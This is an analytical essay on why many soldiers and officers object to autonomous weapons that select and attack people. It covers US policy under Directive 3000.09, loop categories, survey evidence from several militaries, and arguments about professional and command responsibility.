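# Human judgement in lethal force decisions: why many in the military object to machines choosing whom to kill

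## What it means to delegate a lethal decision

Many serving and retired soldiers object to the use of autonomous weapons against people. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States has had a policy on these weapons since 2012, and governments have discussed them since 2014 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty forum.

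It is puzzling that soldiers are often among those who object to these weapons, because they have more to gain from the protection the machines offer than almost anyone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the rescue of the two-person crew of an American F-15E that Iran shot down on the night of 2 April 2026. The rescue took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Bondar and Mande conclude that it makes moral as well as economic sense to send machines to the front and pull people back.

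Some of the resistance may come from doubt that autonomous weapons would protect troops. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would stop autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire against American troops. Better engineering might prevent friendly fire, but it would not resolve an objection to delegation itself. Judging that objection requires knowing which decisions a machine would take over.

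### One attack, step by step

Ukrainian and Russian units routinely carry out drone strikes on targets such as a truck parked beside a farmhouse. CSIS counts three to six people on the team for a single first-person-view drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by its camera. The team includes a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

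The operator first has to find the truck by watching the feeds. Software already helps with this. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, combines drone video, satellite images, data from acoustic detectors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. The crew must then identify what they have found, since a farmer may own a truck of the same shape. Automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, but a person still confirms the target.

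The crew then check the target against the law and their rules of engagement, the orders that say when, where and against whom a force may fire. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, writing in The Blaze (2026), describes the shorthand that air defenders use. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order, under "weapons tight" only at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. A machine could apply the parts of such orders that someone can write down as a boundary, a time window or a class of target. It would have more trouble with the parts that depend on reading a scene, such as judging whether the men walking away from the truck have given up the fight.

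The commander is responsible for weighing civilian harm. Before striking a truck near a farmhouse, for example, the commander must consider who may be inside and whether destroying the truck is worth the danger to them. Software can count the people in view and model the blast. But lives and military gains have no common unit, so a machine could compare them only by using a weighting that people had set beforehand or that it had learned from examples people supplied.

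The commander authorises the strike and the pilot flies the drone into the truck. Software can separate these two steps, even though they look like one act. Once the commander has approved the target, the drone can steer the last stretch alone, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Afterwards someone looks at the damage, decides whether to strike again and, if the truck turns out to have been the farmer's, whether to investigate. Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike, but it cannot judge whether the unit should have wanted that result.

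It is hard to say how close anyone has come to handing the whole sequence to a machine. CSIS states in one place that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The discrepancy indicates how loosely even specialists use the word "autonomous".

Two legal duties govern the middle of the sequence. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at military targets, so it applies mainly to identification. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers judge proportionality by what the attacker could reasonably expect at the time, so the number of civilians a strike actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful. Somebody therefore has to form an expectation. The commander in the farmhouse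 case forms one about a single truck and a single building, but a commander who releases an autonomous weapon has to form one in advance for every attack the weapon might make.

### Deploying a weapon, choosing a target, firing

People who argue about "the decision to kill" may mean any of three decisions: to deploy a weapon at a certain place and time, to choose a particular target, or to fire. A person can make one of these decisions and delegate the others to a machine.

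In debates about autonomous weapons, a human is *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, *on the loop* if they supervise the weapon and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if they cannot intervene in time.

| Weapon and orders | Who deploys it | Who or what chooses the target | Who or what fires | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile aimed at one particular ship | Person | Person | Person | In the loop |
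| Ship's air defence, set to ask permission | Person | Machine proposes | Person | In the loop |
| Ship's air defence, set to fire unless stopped | Person | Machine | Machine | On the loop |
| Drone sent to attack any tank of one model, with no radio link | Person | Machine | Machine | Out of the loop |

A person deploys the weapon in every row, so defenders of autonomous weapons have some grounds for saying that a human always decides. Their opponents are concerned with the two columns to the right.

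The arrangement in the second row can be too slow. *Trust in the Machine*, a 2019 paper by Commander Christi Montgomery for the US Naval War College, illustrates this with a fictional destroyer. Its crew have set the air defences to wait for an operator's permission, and supersonic missiles hit the ship before the operator can respond. In her story, the decision that matters is the captain's choice, hours earlier, of how to configure the system.

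American policy classifies weapons partly by who chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon ordered to destroy any tank of that model in a valley would be choosing its own targets.

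Just Security, an online law and policy journal, complained in July 2026 that writers routinely conflate these categories and that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop, whereas the directive's definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises. A weapon can also change category in use. If the link fails, or the engagement ends before the supervisor can react, a human who was on the loop is now out of it.

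NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that senior officers approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. Asked for comment, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is about current systems, which the doctrine also describes as having a human in the loop, so it does not contradict the shift expected in the future.

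Software that only proposes or ranks targets, while a person decides whether to attack, is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The Indian news agency IANS, summarizing *Washington Post* reporting in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, reported that American forces used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If people made the final selection, no autonomous weapon was involved. CSIS wants the definition to name software explicitly, so that a program that picks targets and directs drones at them counts as a weapon system in its own right.

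### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

The US government and its critics both want people to stay in charge, and they use similar-sounding phrases. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why a force will use the weapon, not manual control of it. An American government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

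Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand and be able to control each use of force. Paul Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, quotes a list by the political theorist Elke Schwarz that suggests how demanding this could be. For Schwarz, proper supervision requires that the user have adequate information about the target, the system and the surroundings, that the system be predictable and well tested, and that a person still have time to step in.

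Thibeau, writing in The Blaze, would have a human authorise each attack in downtown Tehran. In a declared war in the Taiwan Strait, however, he would let an autonomous weapon attack under "weapons free" or "weapons tight", because warships are large, there is little civilian traffic and incoming missiles arrive faster than people can react.

Suppose a commander releases a dozen armed drones for six hours inside a marked area, to attack any ship with the radar signature of a certain class of enemy warship. The commander has studied the traffic and the test results. Lawyers have reviewed the weapon and senior officials have approved it. People have decided how, when, where and why to use force, and the weapon could well satisfy the American standard.

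In the fourth hour, with the radio link jammed, one of the drones selects a ship to attack. Nobody knows which ship it is or that its crew have just signalled their surrender, and nobody could call the drone back if they did. The attack fails the standard of meaningful human control because no person understood that particular use of force or could have controlled it. A homing missile may be just as hard to recall in flight, but a person has looked at the target and chosen it.

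Thibeau answers that soldiers already fire under a posture set by their commander, without asking permission for each shot, and that the commander is responsible for the consequences. This settles who is accountable, but it is a weaker answer in the case of the surrendering crew. A "weapons free" posture permits a human gunner to fire without obliging him to, so he can wait if he notices something odd, whereas the drone will hold back only in circumstances that its designers foresaw.

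Lushenko observes that in practice people often use the two phrases interchangeably, and that neither has much international consensus. Britain's Ministry of Defence combined them in 2024 when it called for "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement".

### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and what it leaves open

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. The current text replaced it on 25 January 2023 and made only modest changes. During the revision, Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the fundamental approach remained sound. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, said the new text did not radically change the policy and called it inadequate partly for that reason.

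Besides human judgment, the Department of Defense requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must have controls they can easily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

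Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, but only if they fire at equipment and not at people. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the officials' approval, which they may give. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

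The directive does not ban any category of weapon or require a person to approve each attack, and the Congressional Research Service corrects news reports that claim otherwise. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. It requires failures to be minimised, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

It is unclear how faithfully the Pentagon follows its own guidance. The radio station KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system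 continuously after deployment. The sample is small, mixes weapons with other tools and includes early-stage projects. Still, the directive requires any weapon that needs senior approval to have a monitoring regime before it enters service.

Because the policy forbids so little, software companies' contract terms can be more restrictive than the policy itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

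In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's secondary title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released the revision by late September, which left the 2023 text as the latest public version.

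Congress has taken more interest in the subject. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Under existing law, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made.

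## What soldiers and officers say when they are asked

Researchers ask military people different questions about autonomous weapons. Some ask whether using such weapons is acceptable, while others ask whether the respondent would go to war beside one or trust it to work. One person's answers can differ, since an officer may trust a machine to hit its target and still think it wrong to let the machine choose that target. The samples also matter, because several are small and the two largest consist of trainees who had not yet taken their first command.

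### Accepting a robot that kills

In 2007, five years before the first version of Directive 3000.09, the US Army Research Office paid for an online survey about robots that can kill. The survey, reported in Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, covered human soldiers, robots controlled by a soldier, and autonomous robots that make their own decisions, including whether to use lethal force. Respondents said whether they accepted the use of each in six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, and in several situations that involved taking human life. The survey closed in October 2007 with 430 complete responses, 127 from people who reported military experience. The table gives the share of these military respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with each use.

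| Use | Human soldier | Robot a soldier controls | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 61% | 32% |
| Average of all six roles | 87% | 79% | 55% |
| Covert operations on home territory | 68% | 58% | 29% |
| Average of all situations that involve taking life | 79% | 70% | 44% |

These respondents accepted an autonomous reconnaissance robot almost as readily as a remote-controlled one, but for crowd control, support was 29 points lower for the autonomous robot. Moshkina and Arkin suggest that people are less willing to accept robots in roles where they expect force against non-combatants.

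The military respondents accepted autonomous robots more readily than the general public did, by 55% to 43% across the roles. More of them also expected robots to save civilian lives, 61% against 50%. But fewer than half of them (44%) accepted an autonomous robot that would take life, compared with 25% of the public.

Moshkina and Arkin told respondents to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war and code of conduct as a human soldier. Support still fell from 70% to 44% when the robot made its own lethal decisions. If respondents accepted the assumption, the drop would reflect an objection to delegation itself rather than fear of unlawful attacks. But many probably did not accept it, since 58% of the military group named danger to civilians as a significant concern.

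Of the same respondents, 58% thought a robot should meet higher ethical standards than a soldier, and 60% agreed that it could refuse an unethical order. If an autonomous robot killed by mistake, 72% would place significant responsibility on its designer, 71% on senior military authorities and 33% on the robot itself. About six in ten expected robots to make wars easier to start.

This sample probably leans towards acceptance. Moshkina and Arkin advertised for volunteers at robotics conferences, in online groups and through magazine articles. They report that 27% of the 234 robotics researchers had a military background, which is about 63 people, or half of the military group. Of the 87 people who left the survey incomplete, 43% stopped at the questions about where lethal robots would be acceptable. Moshkina and Arkin infer that the subject made them uncomfortable, in which case some of the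 strongest objectors are missing. They treat the military results as a rough picture because they could not draw a random sample.

### How few people the 73% may rest on

Military opposition looks much stronger in a poll that the political scientist Charli Carpenter ran through YouGov from 10 to 12 May 2013. Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* prints the full question. The 1,000 American adults polled were first told that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could decide on targets and fire "without a human in the loop". They were then asked how they felt about the trend towards using completely autonomous weapons in war. Of these adults, 39% strongly opposed it, 16% somewhat opposed it, 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure.

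Opposition was higher among people with military ties. According to the University of Massachusetts press release *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 73% of active-duty personnel opposed the weapons, and 65% of them chose the most negative answer available. Overall opposition was 63% among veterans and 62% among people with family in the military.

Hmm.

Both active-duty percentages are shares of the whole active-duty group, but the release does not give the group's size. It was probably very small. Active-duty personnel make up under 1% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population would include fewer than ten. In her summary of the results, Carpenter writes that YouGov matched respondents on military status, which would keep the group close to its share of the population, but in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer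 robots” and why does it matter?*, she writes only that YouGov asked about it.

If the percentages for serving troops come from a plain count, the smallest group that could produce both 73% and 65% is 26 people, with 19 opposed to the weapons, 17 of them strongly. Pollsters often weight answers, though, and an even smaller group could then produce the same figures. The margin of error on the 73% would be about 17 points for a random sample of 26, and about 28 for a sample of ten. The lower end of the range for 26 people is 56%, almost exactly the level of opposition in the whole poll. The 73% is therefore weak evidence that serving troops were more opposed than other Americans. Veterans and military families far outnumber serving troops, so their figures are probably steadier, but they are only seven or eight points above the overall result.

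A pollster can solve this problem by recruiting more military respondents. Human Security Lab's *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* reports a 2024 survey about nuclear weapons, in which researchers at Carpenter's university and YouGov questioned 750 serving personnel and veterans, as well as 750 members of the general population. The margins of error were 3.9 to 4.5 points.

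The written answers to the 2013 poll may be more useful than its military percentages because they give people's reasons. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, Carpenter (2013) coded about half of the answers and found that supporters most often said the weapons would protect American troops. She later wrote for Good Authority, a political science site, that active-duty respondents did not share this reasoning and that their families were more supportive than they were. One active-duty respondent wrote that "humans are the moral check on military actions". Another objected to removing empathy, since a person knows when they are hurting others. A former service member imagined a group that looked like enemy fighters but turned out to be children, and thought that a human might notice the mistake but a machine would not.

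Critics have called the wording of Carpenter's question leading and emotive. She had anticipated part of this criticism by asking half the sample about "lethal robots" and the other half about "robotic weapons". The difference in their answers was within the margin of error, so the complaint about the label does not hold. But the comparison does not show how people would have answered a question that mentioned possible benefits. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, reports that the general public becomes more supportive when told that the weapons are effective or protect troops.

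### Going to war beside a robot

In early 2019, a research group at the Australian Defence Force Academy, which trains future officers, surveyed a far larger military sample of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, believed it was the largest survey of serving personnel on the subject at the time. Nearly all the respondents were between 18 and 24, and about a quarter were women. The Army made up 45% of the sample, the Air Force 33% and the Navy 22%.

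The researchers described robots with four levels of independence, and the cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team that used them on a combat mission.

| What the robot can do | Cadets unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing unless an operator controls every function | 3.3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | 6.0% |
| Use force in set areas, through preprogrammed decisions | about 32% |
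| Use force independently, as a fully autonomous weapon | about 47% |

The cadets' answers changed most when the robot could decide on its own to use force. At this third level, 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing, about 17% were unsure (up from 6.8%), and roughly 32% were unwilling.

Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority, in one place "a significant majority", would be unwilling to deploy with the fully autonomous robot, but their figures for the three services contradict this. In the Navy, 41.9% of respondents were unwilling, compared with 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force, so the overall share cannot exceed 50%. Weighted by the size of each service, it is about 47%.

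A footnote may explain the discrepancy. In it, Galliott and Wyatt say that almost 52% of Army cadets "expressed discomfort" with the third-level robot, including the 16.4% who were unsure. If they counted the fourth level in the same way, their majority includes undecided cadets as well as unwilling ones. It is safer to say that just under half would not deploy with a fully autonomous weapon. The unwilling still outnumbered the willing if more than about one cadet in twenty was unsure, and only 13.2% were willing without reservation.

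Galliott and Wyatt equate the third level with semi-autonomous weapons, but a robot that decides when to use force inside a set area is probably selecting its own targets. The American directive would class it as autonomous. By that definition, slightly more than half of the cadets would go to war beside an autonomous weapon as long as people had fixed its area and rules in advance.

Navy midshipmen were the least resistant to full autonomy. Army cadets were the most resistant to the third-level robot, which 14% of them rejected outright, compared with 7.8% of Navy respondents. The kind of fighting each service expects may explain part of the difference, since a ship's crew meets few civilians and an infantry platoon may meet many. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that service culture is the whole explanation, because respondents from the three services had so far done most of their training together.

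The cadets also rated ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks by how much each affected their willingness to deploy. Between 83% and 89% considered it important to reduce harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians. Cost savings, which defence planners often cite in favour of autonomous systems, mattered to 26.5%. Fewer than 12% considered it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt call a warning sign that the cadets need more ethics training.

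| Risk | Cadets who rated it important |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% |
| Safety | 83% |
| Loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Accountability | 59.4% |
| Weaker command authority | 53.8% |
| Weaker unit cohesion | 45.4% |

By contrast, 18.4% rated a conflict with the values of their service as unimportant or somewhat unimportant. These cadets worried more about whether the robot would work and whether anyone could control it than about its effect on their profession. Better engineering could address much of that concern. Loss of control is harder to classify, since a cadet may dislike it in principle or may only fear a malfunction.

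The question asked the cadets to picture themselves standing near the robot, which steered their answers towards concerns about safety. Someone might refuse for fear of being shot by the robot but have no objection to its use elsewhere. The word "robot" may also have affected the answers. Twenty-seven cadets were reluctant to deploy with a robot even when a person controlled all of its functions, although the Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that those cadets would refuse to serve in a unit that had such a turret.

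### What makes officers trust a weapon less

Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, tried to isolate how different features of a weapon affect trust in it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers, most aged 36 to 55, at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American services draw their generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, he reported for West Point's Modern War Institute.

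Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers also use to learn which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army adopts in a large war against an equal opponent. A computer assembled every description at random from nine features:

- whether the system works on the ground, in the air or in space
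- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of soldiers it saves
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulates it
- which other country has it

After each description, the officer rated their trust in the system from one to five. One description might be of a fully autonomous strike drone with high precision and 20 civilian casualties, and the next might be of a supervised ground system that only relays messages. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can compare the average rating of all the fully autonomous systems with that of all the supervised ones and attribute the difference to autonomy. Each officer gave nine ratings, which produced over 800 observations in total.

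Lushenko published the detailed results in January 2026, with the ratings converted to a scale on which 0 is strong distrust, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong trust. Officers trusted fully autonomous systems least, with an average rating of 0.59. They trusted systems that shared control between human and machine most, with an average of 0.68, and manually operated systems ranked in between.

A score of 0.59 is slightly on the trusting side of neutral, so the officers did not reject autonomous systems entirely. However, that average includes systems that only collect intelligence. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust further. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

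Each description gave the system's precision and civilian toll separately from its autonomy, so the lower trust in autonomous systems is hard to explain as just a guess that they would miss more often or kill more bystanders. As in the 2007 survey, some resistance to delegation seems to remain even after the researcher specifies how well the machine behaves.

Consequences affected the officers' trust more than autonomy did. Their trust was 0.31 of a point lower for a system with the highest civilian toll tested than for one that caused no more than two civilian casualties. That drop was over three times the one for full autonomy. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11. These comparisons depend partly on the options Lushenko chose, since a more extreme death toll would have a larger effect. Still, the officers trusted a system less whenever it killed more than about 20 civilians, however much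 it helped the mission.

Some of those asked weighed civilian lives directly against their own soldiers' lives. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American troops, but distrusted any system that could cause one or two thousand civilian casualties to save at most two troops. The legal duty of proportionality does not compare numbers of lives in this way.

Officers also trusted regulated systems more than unregulated ones. Lushenko emphasised international law in his first account, but the difference between the 2026 figures for international and American regulation, 0.67 and 0.66, is not statistically significant. Officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether China, Russia or an ally had the same technology, or on whether the system operated on land, in the air or in space.

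Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which he distinguishes from judging its conduct to be rightful. By that definition, an officer could consider a weapon immoral and still give it a high trust score. But the officers probably did not use the word so narrowly, given how much they cared about oversight and civilian deaths.

The 2026 paper presents the October 2023 survey as evidence about strategic decisions, meaning leaders' deliberations about whether and how to use force. But the scenario officers read describes a technology the Army uses in a war, and does not mention advice to presidents or commanders about escalation. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from the battlefield to the war room, especially among senior officers who connect the two, and invites researchers who disagree to repeat the experiment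 with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the results bear more directly on weapons and battlefield systems than on decisions to go to war.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) notes that researchers have often assumed junior personnel will trust AI in future wars, and the cadets did trust the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed a great deal to the mission. The reason is unclear because the groups differ in age, rank and experience, and neither is a representative sample.

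### Evidence from other forces

Troops may distrust a machine even when a person controls it. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that the American specialists who direct air strikes for ground forces preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings, according to the Modern War Institute article. A drone has a human pilot, so an objection to letting a machine decide cannot explain the preference. Some of the reluctance about autonomous weapons in surveys may likewise arise because no person aboard shares the danger.

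*Moral values related to autonomous weapon systems*, a paper from December 2019, found that military personnel in the Dutch Ministry of Defence were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about drones with human operators. Civilians in a parallel study were too. Comparing the two weapons is useful because both are uncrewed and they differ mainly in who makes the decisions. The samples were small, and the two studies do not allow a direct comparison between soldiers and civilians.

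In Britain, Miron and colleagues studied senior officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College in 2025. According to Lushenko, they found that the officers relied on a defined set of considerations when judging AI for tactical, operational or strategic decisions, which is largely consistent with his own conclusions. He also mentions research on South Korean soldiers, but considers it more descriptive than experimental and not directly about trust.

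Other studies have addressed the subject indirectly. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* covers surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. It deals with the acceptability of military AI and cyberwarfare in general, so it is only loosely relevant to weapons that choose their own targets. A US Army laboratory asked more than 130 soldiers, mostly Americans and some of them straight after field exercises, what features they would like in an intelligent weapon and what limits they would put on its autonomy. Soldiers can answer those questions without revealing whether they think anyone should build the weapon.

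### Where the answers agree, and who has yet to give them

Across these surveys, the more independently a machine can use lethal force, the less military respondents accept it. Neither independence nor lethality alone seems to be enough to make them object. The 2007 respondents were comfortable with an autonomous scout, the Australian cadets with a robot that performed routine functions on its own, and the war-college officers with automation that left a person some control.

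It is much less certain that soldiers object more than civilians do. Carpenter's poll suggests that they do, but its active-duty group was very small, and Moshkina and Arkin found their military respondents more accepting than the public. The Australian evidence does not settle the question, because opposing a weapon is different from refusing to serve beside it. In a 2019 campaign poll, 59% of Australian civilians opposed autonomous weapons, compared with the 47% of cadets who would not deploy with one.

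Most of the evidence comes from trainee officers. About 1,300 of them took part in the Australian and American cadet surveys, compared with nearly 100 officers at the war colleges. Few of the trainees can have seen combat. Enlisted soldiers, who would do much of the work of operating these weapons, are even less represented. Galliott and Wyatt called for a survey of non-commissioned officers and long-serving enlisted soldiers, because these soldiers advise young officers in the field and influence what a unit is prepared to use. They point out that a platoon may leave behind a robot it distrusts.

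Most of the samples come from Western forces, and nearly everyone in them was judging a weapon they had never used. Using one could change their minds. A soldier might worry less after months of reliable service or lose trust in it after one bad strike. People's stated views of a machine may also differ from how they treat its advice, so *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave West Point cadets a target-identification task. Ukrainian drone crews already confirm targets that software has recognised, so they could answer from experience.

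## Killing as a responsibility of the military profession

Some of the military resistance in these surveys seems to be to delegation itself. One explanation is that many soldiers see the decision to kill as a responsibility of their profession, which they have no right to hand to anything outside it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Killing is normally a grave wrong. Society permits soldiers to do it because they are trained to judge when force is justified, bound by law and answerable for their actions.
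2. A machine is none of these in the sense that matters. Engineers can train its software and write legal limits into it, but it does not understand the limits, and nobody can call it to account.
3. When a machine decides whom to kill, the killing therefore lacks the features that made it permissible for soldiers.
4. A military that hands over the decision gives up what separates soldiering from mere killing.

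The idea is old in American military law. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Lieutenant Commander Jonathan Alexander (2025) quotes the Lieber Code, the instructions that governed the Union Army from 1863. Under the code, men who take up arms in war "do not cease on this account to be moral beings".

Modern law partly supports the claim that soldiers may kill because they are trained, bound and answerable. Members of a state's armed forces may kill enemy combatants without being prosecuted, and those forces must have a responsible command and a disciplinary system that enforces the law. But the permission comes with membership, so a conscript with six weeks of training has it, as does a careless or cruel soldier. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a machine needs no such permission because it is equipment that a lawful force uses, like a howitzer. That reply is convincing only if someone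 in the force still answers for what the machine does.

### What MacBride thinks soldiers bring to the decision

John MacBride served in the Canadian Army from 1969 to 2002 and then worked in Canada's foreign ministry until 2013. In April 2015 he attended a week of CCW talks in Geneva with a delegation of campaigners, and a month later he explained his objection in *A Veteran’s Perspective on “Killer Robots”*, published by Just Security. He gives most of the parts of the argument, though he does not set them out as premises.

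MacBride welcomes robots that find explosives, search for survivors or do engineering work, but he objects to machines that decide whether, when and at what to fire. He argues that such a machine lacks the skills, knowledge, intelligence, training, experience, humanity and morality of soldiers. Soldiers also bring to the decision an awareness of what is happening around them and an understanding of the laws of war.

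Software might one day match some of these abilities. A machine could store the whole law of war and track more of its surroundings than any soldier can, so this part of the objection may weaken as the technology improves. Humanity and morality are harder to engineer, and objections based on them concern what sort of being should make the decision, however well a machine performs.

MacBride also recalls the maxim, derived from the nineteenth-century German strategist Helmuth von Moltke, that no plan survives contact with the enemy. Programmers would have to anticipate battlefield situations from a laboratory, probably years in advance, so a weapon could break the law without malfunctioning. A commander's plan goes out of date just as quickly, but armies train soldiers to notice when it has and hold them responsible for what they do instead. This difference is the essay's best support for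 treating lethal decisions as professional work.

### A dispute about what soldiers are like

MacBride reports that an expert at the Geneva talks described soldiers as "openly racist and nationalistic, acting out of hate, anger, and other degrading motivations". The head of the US delegation objected, speaking personally as a veteran, and MacBride strongly supports him.

MacBride does not name the expert, but the words match the philosopher Patrick Lin's written testimony in *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (2015). Lin wrote this about "many soldiers", a narrower group than in MacBride's version. He was testing the claim that killing a person demands a respect that machines cannot give. He asked whether respect is a real requirement or a romantic notion, since very few soldiers think about an enemy's hopes and fears each time they pull a trigger.

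MacBride objects to the description but does not answer the question, and he concedes that long periods of combat can dehumanise soldiers and their commanders. Lin's point is damaging if soldiers may kill only because they are virtuous, but less so if they may kill because they are capable of moral judgement and others hold them to it. The medical profession keeps its licence to operate on people even though some doctors are careless, partly because it can discipline them. Lin accepts part of this, noting that soldiers can at least act for the right reasons, whereas a robot cannot act for reasons at all.

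The American objection also shows that pride in the profession need not lead to opposition to autonomous weapons. The U.S. Delegation's formal statement on the day Lin spoke, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), does not include the remark. In that statement, the delegation rejected the claim that the Martens Clause outlaws autonomous weapons as a category. The clause is a treaty provision that refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. The delegation added that autonomous functions might sometimes be preferable to the weapons then in use.

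### Who answers when a machine kills wrongly

A soldier who murders a prisoner can stand trial for it, and sometimes the soldier's superiors can too. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This principle, called command responsibility, makes commanders liable for their own failure to act, not for everything their subordinates do.

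The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly because it presupposes that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. It also requires that the commander had some warning. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a system acting at machine speed may give no warning before the harm occurs, and so rejects the view that a commander who has read a weapon's specifications should have known what it would do. The state remains responsible under international law for what its armed forces do with the weapon, so it could owe compensation even if no individual was guilty.

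A commander who knowingly sends an autonomous weapon to massacre civilians is still personally guilty of the crime. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, John Danaher notes that the law has long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended the wrong.

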